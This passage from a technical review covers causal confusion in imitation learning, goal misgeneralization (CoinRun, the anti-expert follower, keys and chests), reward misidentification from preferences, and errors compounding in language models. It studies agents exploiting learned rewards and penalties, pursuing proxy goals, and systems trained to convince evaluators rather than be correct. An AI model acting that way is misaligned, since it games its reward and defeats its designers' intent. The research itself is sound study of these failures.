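In Ortega and colleagues' game, $e$ is 0.25, so the push toward the wrong arm is 0.90 and the push back is 0.38. The two balance when about 14% of the feedback is false. Below that rate, the learner eventually leaves the wrong arm, and above it, the learner can remain stuck there forever.

### What the learner's own rollouts add

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, counterfactual teaching, that avoids the delusion. The learner acts, and at each step an expert who knows the hidden variable names the action she would take. The loss depends on the probability the learner gave to the expert's action, but the run continues with the learner's own action. This closely resembles DAgger, though DAgger was designed to correct for the shift in states. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks if the learner can predict the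 expert exactly, whereas with a hidden variable, queries to the expert remain necessary however much data the learner has.

Recordings can't replace the queries, because if the learner picks a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The engineer could switch to another recording that begins with the learner's action, but the prize may have been elsewhere in that run.

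Swamy and colleagues show that learning from rollouts can work even without expert queries. GAIL, for example, discourages a learner from reopening a door with a frog behind it, because doing so would make its rollout unlike any of the expert's.

Their theory covers hidden contexts that stay fixed throughout a run. If the history eventually reveals the context and the learner can recover from early mistakes, methods that use the learner's own rollouts match the expert's average performance in the long run, but methods that use only recordings may not. In simulated control tasks, policies trained with rollouts used history to identify the context, while those trained only on recordings performed worse with history than without it. Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt that the recordings-only remedies for the copycat problem can have strong guarantees.

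Past camera readings are still useful when the hazard changes during a run. A policy that follows the majority of the last three readings is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90% for one that uses only the latest. A clone that also receives the light won't learn this majority rule from recordings, because the light already shows the previous state of the hazard and older readings add nothing. In the learner's own rollouts, the light shows only a choice the learner made from those readings, so remembering the readings themselves would help.

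### Which causal graphs permit imitation

History doesn't help if the hidden variable changes at every step and leaves no lasting trace. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when a learner can still match the expert, assuming that an engineer knows the causal graph but never sees $Y$, the outcome used to judge the driving.

Their main example uses drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars, $Z$, and a driver's acceleration, $X$. It doesn't show the tail light of the car in front, $L$, which the driver could see. In both graphs below, $Z$ also influences the tail light, the acceleration and the outcome.

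```
Cannot be imitated             Can be imitated

tail light → acceleration      tail light → acceleration
tail light → outcome           acceleration → outcome
acceleration → outcome
```

In the graph on the left, the correct acceleration depends on the tail light. Zhang and colleagues give a version with on-off variables in which the driver always succeeds. A clone that matches her accelerations as closely as $Z$ allows succeeds half the time, and no other policy based on $Z$ does better. In the graph on the right, the driver still reacts to the light, but the light affects the outcome only through her acceleration. The learner can therefore do as well as she does by accelerating at random, with the same frequencies as the driver for each value of $Z$.

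The general condition is the π-backdoor criterion. It requires a set of inputs $Z$ that the learner can observe, such that

$$(Y \perp X \mid Z) \quad \text{in } G_{\underline{X}},$$

where $G_{\underline{X}}$ is the causal graph without the arrows out of $X$. In other words, once $Z$ is known, the expert's action must carry no further information about the outcome except through its own effects. Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation is possible if and only if such a set exists, and the right policy is then $\pi(x \mid z) = P(x \mid z)$. This is ordinary cloning, but with a carefully chosen set of inputs.

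Adding an input can break the condition. In another highway experiment, the recordings also showed whether a car on the left was braking. That car reacted to the same tail light and also to the weather, which affected the outcome. Its braking therefore linked the tail light to the weather, even though neither influenced the other. If the car brakes when the tail light is off, bad weather becomes the more likely explanation. The policy without this input nearly reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.0018, compared with 0.2937 for the policy with it. An extra input can therefore make imitation worse even in a single decision, where the learner has no earlier actions to misread.

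Even when imitation is impossible in general for a given graph, it is sometimes possible for the particular probabilities in the recordings. Suppose the recordings include a variable $S$, and the action affects the outcome only through $S$. The learner can then look for a policy that satisfies $P(s \mid do(\pi)) = P(s)$, provided the engineer can calculate the left side from the recordings. Such a policy succeeds as often as the expert, though it may act differently in the same case. In a test with images of digits, the distribution of outcomes for a policy found this way differed from the expert's by 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for plain cloning.

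### Several decisions in a row

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to runs with several actions. In one example, the expert driver reacts to car horns, but the learner has cameras and no microphone. If the cameras show everything that makes other drivers honk, the learner can work out when a horn is sounding. Without a side camera, it may not be able to, and in a binary version of the example its success rate falls from 100% to 50%.

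Self-delusion also occurs in a case with two hidden coins. The expert sees the first coin, and her first action shows which way it landed. A reading then shows whether the two coins differ, and her second action copies the reading. She always succeeds, because success requires only that the two actions differ exactly when the second coin is heads, and hers always do. Anyone watching her could work out the second coin from her first action and the reading. The learner sees the reading too, but its first action was a guess that reveals nothing about either coin, so it succeeds only half the time. An older criterion for estimating the effects of several actions does not rule out this case.

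Kumor and colleagues' criterion starts with the last action and works backward. For each action $X_i$, let $G'_i$ be the graph in which the learner's rules have already replaced the expert's for all later actions. There must be a set $Z_i$ of inputs available before $X_i$ that makes one of these true:

- $(X_i \perp Y \mid Z_i)$ in $G'_i$ without the arrows out of $X_i$, as in the case of a single action
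- $X_i$ no longer influences $Y$ in $G'_i$, because the later actions make up for any mistake.

They prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

Cloning can still be useful when a problem fails the test, because the test requires an exact match with the expert's outcomes in every model that fits the graph. The hazard example fails because the hazard influences both the expert and the outcome, and the learner never observes it directly. Yet the camera-only policy takes the right action 90% of the time.

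### Causal imitation on long tasks

Checking the criterion is impractical when a run has a thousand steps, and plain cloning lets errors compound even with the right inputs. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) address both problems in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. They compute the safe inputs for a short window of time steps and reuse them throughout the run. Reusing them is correct if hidden influences reach back only a fixed number of steps and the causal structure stays the same.

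They then train policies on these inputs with two existing algorithms that learn from both recordings and the learner's own rollouts. SQIL applies reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the learner's. IQ-Learn estimates the value of each action so that the expert's choices rate well.

The tests used two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, walking through mazes. The ant's learner could not observe which way the ant was facing, and a hidden wind disturbed its compass. Hidden tremors affected the humanoid learner's vibration sensor. The causal versions of each algorithm ignored the disturbed sensor. For the final test, the experimenters changed the distribution of the wind or tremors.

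| Success rate | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

The ordinary versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn stayed at or near zero in all four mazes. Ignoring the disturbed sensor was clearly decisive for the ant, but in the large humanoid maze the differences were within the margin of error, and even the expert rarely succeeded. Causal cloning also fell further behind the expert as runs grew longer, from 89% of the expert's success rate in the ant's medium maze to 31% in the humanoid's. Choosing the right inputs therefore did not stop errors from compounding.

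Unlike in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the shift here came from outside the policy. While the wind kept its original distribution, the ordinary algorithms did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better. Tagor and colleagues conclude that an engineer can't detect this kind of confounding during training, and that even test rollouts wouldn't reveal it unless the conditions changed. Their method relies on a known causal graph, which in these mazes showed which sensor to drop. They acknowledge that the ant's hidden orientation violates the strict condition for imitation, so the results show that a learner can do well without meeting that condition.

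### Using the past as an instrument

Sometimes the hidden variable is a disturbance in the expert's actions rather than something she knows. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot trying to fly a small drone straight in a persistent wind. The recordings contain the drone's actual heading, which is the pilot's intended heading plus the effect of the wind.

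A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Let $s_t$ be the drone's sideways distance from its path and $a_t$ its sideways movement, so that $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$. The pilot tries to correct half the distance at each step. Each gust $u_t$ is independent of the others, has variance $\sigma^2$ and affects two steps:

$$a_t = -0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}.$$

The gust $u_{t-1}$ has already helped to move the drone to $s_t$, and it is still pushing the same way. A drone that is too far left is therefore often still drifting left, and the pilot seems to correct less than she intends. In the long run the variance of $s_t$ is $4\sigma^2$, so cloning by least squares gives a slope of

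$$-0.5 + \frac{\text{Cov}(u_{t-1}, s_t)}{\text{Var}(s_t)} = -0.5 + \frac{\sigma^2}{4\sigma^2} = -0.25.$$

The clone corrects only a quarter of its distance from the path, and further recordings will give the same figure. In the same wind, the variance of that distance is twice the pilot's.

Economists deal with such problems by using an instrument, a variable that changes the input for reasons unrelated to the confounder. Swamy and colleagues use the previous state, $s_{t-1}$, which meets the three requirements:

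- It is independent of the gust $u_{t-1}$, which came later.
- It affects the current action only through the current state.
- It helps to predict the current state.

In the drone example, the instrument gives the pilot's true correction:

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(a_t, s_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(s_t, s_{t-1})} = \frac{-1.5\,\sigma^2}{3\,\sigma^2} = -0.5.$$

For nonlinear policies, the equivalent condition is that the prediction errors average to zero for every value of the previous state, $\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi(s_t) \mid s_{t-1}] = 0$. Swamy and colleagues developed two algorithms based on this condition. DoubIL learns to generate current states from previous ones and can use a simulator to do so, while ResiduIL needs only the recordings. They report that both compared favorably with plain cloning in simulated control tasks.

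This works only if the noise adds to the expert's action and the engineer knows how long the noise lasts. If gusts last longer, the engineer must use an older state as the instrument, which predicts the current state less well. The method also estimates the expert's actions only in the states she visited, so it doesn't prevent errors from compounding in other states.

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, combines this kind of noise with information that the expert has and the learner lacks. In the DML-IL algorithm, the policy receives the history $h_t$ so that it can infer some of what the expert knew. The instrument is the history up to $k$ steps earlier, where $k$ is a known limit on how long the noise lasts:

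$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

Shao proves guarantees on how fast the learned policy improves with more data, and reports that it outperformed earlier methods in simulated airline ticket pricing and robot control. The algorithm needs no rollouts or expert queries. But if the history includes past actions, the policy could still rely on its own guesses as the bandit learner did, because removing the noise doesn't change the fact that the policy chose those actions itself.

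### Language models and their own mistakes

A language model learns to predict text written mostly by people, but when it generates text, its own words become part of its input. Ortega and colleagues argue that the model should treat those words as interventions. They imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu, then takes its own guess as evidence that they are, even though the customer repeatedly corrects it. They expect the problem to be small when the rest of the conversation is informative.

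Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier errors in a model's context make later errors more likely. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to reach that point.

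A longer context alone could have caused the decline, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically count again.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

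The experimenters set the history themselves, so this is good evidence that the errors caused the decline. It is weaker evidence of self-delusion in Ortega and colleagues' sense, because the task gave the model all the information it needed. The unknown may instead be the kind of text the model is continuing, since a history full of wrong sums is evidence of an author who adds badly. Sinha and colleagues similarly compare the effect to a drift toward an error-prone personality.

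Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of producing the most likely continuation, which would fit Swamy and colleagues' finding that learners benefit from their own rollouts. Or the models may have worked out each turn from scratch, since the context no longer contained their earlier reasoning and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

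## From wrong cues to wrong goals in trained agents

A learner that relies on a misleading correlate can fail at its task, like a car that stops at a red light and never restarts, or it can skillfully do the wrong thing. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) points out that researchers have mostly studied causal confusion as a reason why agents fail to learn any goal-directed behavior, although it can also make them optimize for the wrong goal.

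Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. Most experiments on it train agents with reinforcement learning rather than on recordings of an expert.

### Wrong goals, incompetence and wrong rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) formally defines goal misgeneralization. An agent trains on a reward $R$, the intended objective, and then the environment changes. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if it now earns little of $R$ but still acts capably, as if it were optimizing some other reward $R'$. An incompetent agent also earns little of $R$, but no $R'$ explains its behavior well.

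To tell the two apart, they compare two explanations of a run $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The sum on the left covers possible goals, and the sum on the right covers "devices", policies that nobody has optimized for any goal. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

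Langosco and colleagues tested this measure on runs in a grid maze. Runs that went to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent with a goal. Runs that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start had a 7% probability. Simple rules produced these runs, so the test shows only that the measure can work. The devices in the test could sense only the square in front of them, and a richer set of devices might explain more runs without a goal. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

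*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if one can view the model as performing that task well. The model must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform the task. It need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

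This definition is perhaps too easy to apply. Shah and colleagues say that a skin-cancer classifier that took rulers in photographs as a sign of malignancy can count as having the goal of detecting rulers. One could equally say that it relied on a nuisance correlate, without mentioning goals. However, they require their main examples to perform nearly optimally on some non-trivial task. The light-following policy in the hazard example would probably fail that requirement because it only repeats its first action.

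A misspecified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. The feedback rewarded something other than what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how the agent scores on its training reward, which is high when the reward is misspecified and poor when the agent misgeneralizes its goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the same system can have both problems.

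### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization is an experiment with CoinRun, a video game that generates its own levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went competently to the end of the level.

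Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it far more reliably in the test, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure. They also found that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the test.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of whether the agent is seeking the coin, because an agent running to the right hits many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), another replication, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomized levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so it may not have been completely indifferent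 to the coin.

It is also unclear what the agent was pursuing instead. In training, the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were always in the same place, so "go to the wall" fits the behavior as well as "go right". Langosco and colleagues tested the two explanations with a wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favors "go right".

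But the learner also has a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two networks had learned to track different correlates, so the agent may not have had a single goal. Going right might also be just a reflex, combined with skill at avoiding obstacles.

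In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Its training had not determined whether color or shape mattered, so whether the gem was the wrong goal depends on what the designers intended.

In the other experiment, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Having a key helps to open a chest, so the agent had learned a true cause of reward rather than a nuisance correlate, but it kept collecting keys past the point where they helped.

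### The agent that followed a bad guide

Shah and colleagues' main example came from an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent has to visit colored spheres in a simulated 3D landscape, in an order that changes from run to run. It gets a reward for a correct visit and a penalty for an incorrect one. In training, it sometimes had a partner that always visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow this partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

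For the test, the experimenters replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than a random policy, though it still navigated well around obstacles. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the problem and start exploring. When the experimenters turned its view upside down instead, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This failure was plain incompetence, and it led to smaller penalties.

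The causal graph has the same shape as the one for the brake light. The correct order determines both the partner's path and the agent's rewards:

```
correct order  →  partner's path
      ↓
rewards for visiting the spheres
```

Swapping in the anti-expert is an intervention on the partner's path. The path no longer shows the correct order, but the agent still follows it. The agent was not rewarded for following, though its training included an extra loss for predicting the partner's position, which probably made the partner easier to track.

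### Rewards learned from preferences

The agents above trained on a correct reward. When nobody can write one down, engineers often learn one from comparisons between pairs of runs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the learned reward relies on the wrong features.

The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to each step of a run, and the run's total is $\hat r(\tau)$. Training adjusts the model so that

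$$P(\tau_B \text{ preferred to } \tau_A) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\tau_B)}}{e^{\hat r(\tau_A)} + e^{\hat r(\tau_B)}}$$

agrees with the recorded preferences. A policy then learns by reinforcement learning to maximize $\hat r$.

Tien and colleagues used three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The runs came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. A program compared the runs by true reward, so the preferences contained no mistakes. The largest dataset had 52,326 comparisons.

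| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Policy trained on | Score by learned reward | Score by true reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| | | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| | | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1.3% |
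| | | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97.0% |

The learned reward predicted preferences well on all three tasks. But it scored the bad policy above the good one every time, so weak policy optimization did not cause the failures.

In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward doesn't depend on the joints' speed, but speed correlated slightly with reward in the recordings, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. That weight made little difference on the recorded runs, but when the robot spins very fast, it adds more to the predicted reward than reaching the target would. The optimization had moved the robot into states that weren't in the reward model's training data.

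Speed is a nuisance variable here, and the Reacher policy did better the fewer such variables the reward model received. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was a real cause of reward but the model learned the wrong function of it. The recorded spoons nearly always approached from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. A robot trained on this reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

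The failure was larger when the reward model lacked information about where the food went. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4.0% of the time. With full information, it succeeded 97.3% of the time, apparently with a larger network than the one in the table. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information missing still succeeded 99.0% of the time, so only the reward model needed that information.

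Noise in the preferences also lowered the policies' performance, sometimes without lowering the reward models' accuracy on comparisons. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

More data or capacity helped in some cases. Larger reward networks steadily improved performance on Feeding when trained on all the comparisons, but not on Reacher. In HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, a reward model trained on the largest dataset correctly preferred the good policy, so the poor policy it produced was probably a failure of reinforcement learning rather than the reward model.

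Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. Penalizing the policy for leaving the reward model's training data made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. They then retrained both the reward model and the policy over 50 rounds, each time comparing ten new runs from the current policy with each other and with the old runs. The reward model still made few mistakes on held-out comparisons, but the policy still did badly. They describe this test as preliminary, so more comparisons or a better choice of runs might still work.

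These failures fall between the two categories described earlier. The policy scores highly on the reward it received, so with respect to the policy, the reward is misspecified. But the preferences were correct, and the reward model learned the wrong reward from them.

### How a misgeneralizing agent differs from a confused clone

In all these cases, several rules fit the training data and the learner settled on one that tracks a correlate of what the designers wanted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states as a lemma that if the training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that optimizes the wrong one elsewhere. The lemma doesn't predict which goal the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback,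 as keys do compared with chests.

The failures differ in what has to change before they appear. To show this with the hazard example, we can give the learner one point for each step on which it does what the expert would do. Reinforcement learning scores each policy on its own rollouts, where following the camera earns 0.90 points per step and following the light earns only about 0.55. It therefore favors the camera over the light, the correlate that misled the clone.

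Now suppose that every training road has a roadside sign that lights up exactly when the hazard is on. The driver's actions don't affect the sign, so a policy that follows it scores a perfect 1.00 in its own rollouts. Reinforcement learning will therefore favor the sign over the camera, as will de Haan and colleagues' mask search. The mistake shows only on a road where the sign is broken. If the sign flashes at random, the policy's score drops to 0.50.

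| Learner | Training data | What usually changes when it fails | Where the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | the expert's runs | who is acting | rollouts in the same environment |
| Agent with a correct reward | its own rollouts | the environment | rollouts in a changed environment |
| Agent with a learned reward | comparisons of recorded runs, then its own rollouts | the policy that the reward model has to judge | the true reward of its rollouts |

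A learned reward is therefore more like a cloned policy than the CoinRun agent is. It trains on runs that other policies produced, and it fails when a new policy generates its inputs, even if the environment stays the same.

Shah and colleagues describe two cases in which an agent with a correct reward also changed its own inputs. In one, a small grid world, the agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. An agent trained on 25-step runs nearly always had monsters around it. In a 200-step run, it often destroyed them all but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The experimenters had only made the run longer, and the agent changed its own inputs by destroying the monsters. An agent trained on 100-step runs behaved almost the same as one trained on 200-step runs.

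In the other grid world, trees grow back faster when more of them are left, and the agent never stops learning. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The experimenters had not changed the environment. It is questionable whether this agent had the wrong goal, since it may not have learned yet what happens when few trees are left. It recovered, which a fixed clone can't do, because it kept training on its own experience. When the experimenters instead stopped trees from growing back on a bare field, the trees died out for good.

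### Randomizing the cue

The remedy for the roadside sign is to break it during training. Suppose that in a share $\alpha$ of the training runs, an engineer sets the sign by coin toss at each step, and that the learner uses only its current inputs. The sign is then wrong with probability $\alpha/2$, and the camera is wrong with probability 0.1. When they disagree, following the sign is still the better choice if

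$$0.1\,(1 - \alpha/2) > 0.9\,(\alpha/2),$$

which means for any $\alpha$ below 20%. With a perfect camera, any positive share is enough to make the camera the better choice. In CoinRun the coin is in plain view, which may be part of the reason why 2% of the levels went so far.

But the gain from following the camera can be very small. With a perfect camera and $\alpha = 2\%$, the sign is wrong at only one step in a hundred. A learner that stops training within a point of the best score may never switch to the camera.

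*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy goal and the true goal call for different behavior in a share $\alpha$ of training levels, then a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly falls short of the best policy by at most $\alpha$ on average. It loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others. If training may return any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can return the one that pursues the proxy.

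Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the levels. The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is its shortfall there,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. The adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. A policy that is optimal in every level has no regret anywhere. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore falls short by at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including one in which the goals always conflict. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, and a weaker guarantee holds if it can't.

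They tested this in three grid mazes where a mouse has to open chests or find cheese. When levels were sampled at random, the agent pursued the proxy goal in two of the mazes until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest method edited levels to make new ones and calculated the best possible score exactly. It was robust in all three mazes at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

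That exact calculation isn't available in most real tasks. When the same method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past runs, it did worse than ordinary sampling in the maze with keys and chests. The agent seldom scored high by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much the agent could improve there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that training can include levels that distinguish the goals and that the reward is reliable in those levels. If no existing training level distinguishes the goals, the adversary can't select one unless its edits can create it. A designer who never thought of the coin being anywhere else might not have written the reward correctly for that case.

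### Why asking about actions may not reveal the goal

Expert queries can correct a clone that follows the light, because its own driving makes the light wrong. On roads where the sign works, the learner's driving never makes the sign wrong, so the expert's answer matches the sign however many times the learner asks. In CoinRun, when the coin is at the end of the level, an expert would answer "go right", which is correct whether the goal is to reach the coin or the end of the level.

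Shah and colleagues show the same ambiguity with an assistant that learns to book flights by watching a user, Alice. She strongly prefers non-stop flights, dislikes night flights and likes low prices. In both recorded choices, she took a non-stop night flight over two flights with a stop. Weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights reproduce both choices. So do weights of 1, −5 and 2, which favor expensive night flights. An assistant with the second set of weights booked the worst flight on the next list.

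The remedy is to ask a question whose answer depends on which candidate goal is correct. Offering Alice two non-stop daytime flights at different prices would show whether she prefers to pay more or less. To choose that question, the engineer or the learner must already suspect that her preference about price is unclear. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the rules that fit the training data and deferring to a person when the rules conflict, though they warn that requiring them all to agree may make a system too cautious.

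*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies a related approach in CoinRun, in which the agent stops and asks an expert for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. The agent may not detect that a coin in the middle of the level is unfamiliar, as a person would, if its networks respond as little to the coin as the critic did in Langosco and colleagues' experiment.

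### Language-model agents

The evidence for goal misgeneralization in language models is thinner. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as $x + y - 3$. When the expression was $6 + 2$, the model asked what 6 was before answering. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. But a model that continues a pattern of dialogues would produce the same output, and calling this a goal adds little to that explanation.

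Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless but which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It might have learned to be informative whatever the question. However, the people who rated its answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues conclude that the case is unclear. They also say they designed many of their examples to show the problem, so we can't use them to judge how common it is.

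More systematic work has begun with simpler agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with over 100 different sequences of training stages and tests each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to see whether an agent's training predicts its behavior.

Some methods help language-model agents cope with new tasks without necessarily giving them the right goal. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) recommends adding small amounts of irrelevant content to an agent's observations during reinforcement learning, which helps it keep its abilities in unfamiliar domains. This resembles randomizing a nuisance variable, but the reported benefit is to the agent's abilities rather than its goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, teaching it to predict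 the consequences of its actions better makes it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

Process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, might catch a wrong goal earlier. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics, where one can check each step separately. That evidence doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over many actions.

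## Robot policies with long memories: copying, forgetting or too little data

Engineers who clone demonstrations for robot arms still have to choose whether to give the policy earlier camera frames. Muller and colleagues faced the same choice with their off-road truck in 2005. Some tasks require earlier frames. If a robot has to put exactly two scoops into a bowl that already contains some, the current frame doesn't show how many it has added. Yet most leading robot policies use only the latest frame or a very short window. Three recent studies disagree about why longer memories cause trouble.

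### Diffusion policies and action chunks

All three studies use diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into actions by removing noise. In training, a program adds noise $\epsilon$ to recorded actions $a$, and a network learns to work out the noise from the result, the observations $o$ and the noise level $k$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\alpha_k a + \sigma_k \epsilon,\; o,\; k)\|^2\big],$$

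where $\alpha_k$ and $\sigma_k$ set the proportions of signal and noise. Such a policy can represent two different ways of doing a task, such as passing a tree on the left or on the right, where a policy trained with squared error would tend to average them.

The actions $a$ form a chunk, a run of consecutive actions that the policy predicts at once. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy predicts again.

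*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why many designers leave history out. Researchers had repeatedly found that image-based policies got worse with it, and each added frame increases the memory and computing time needed for training. In one task in *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), adding five past frames raised the training time from about 10 hours to 22. Much robot-learning research also uses test tasks that don't require memory, so leaving history out doesn't hurt performance on them.

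### Do diffusion policies copy too little?

Torne and colleagues repeated Wen and colleagues' test for copying, which measures how well past actions alone predict the next one. They divided the prediction error on the expert's runs by the error on the policy's rollouts, so a ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's. On three simulated tasks, policies trained by ordinary regression scored above 1, which is consistent with the copycat account. Diffusion policies scored roughly 0.01 to 0.1. Torne and colleagues concluded that diffusion policies instead rely too little on their past actions.

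A low ratio doesn't always indicate a fault. In the hazard example, the camera-only policy has a ratio of about 0.24 but drives far better than the light-following policy. A robot failing for another reason may also move erratically, which would lower its ratio.

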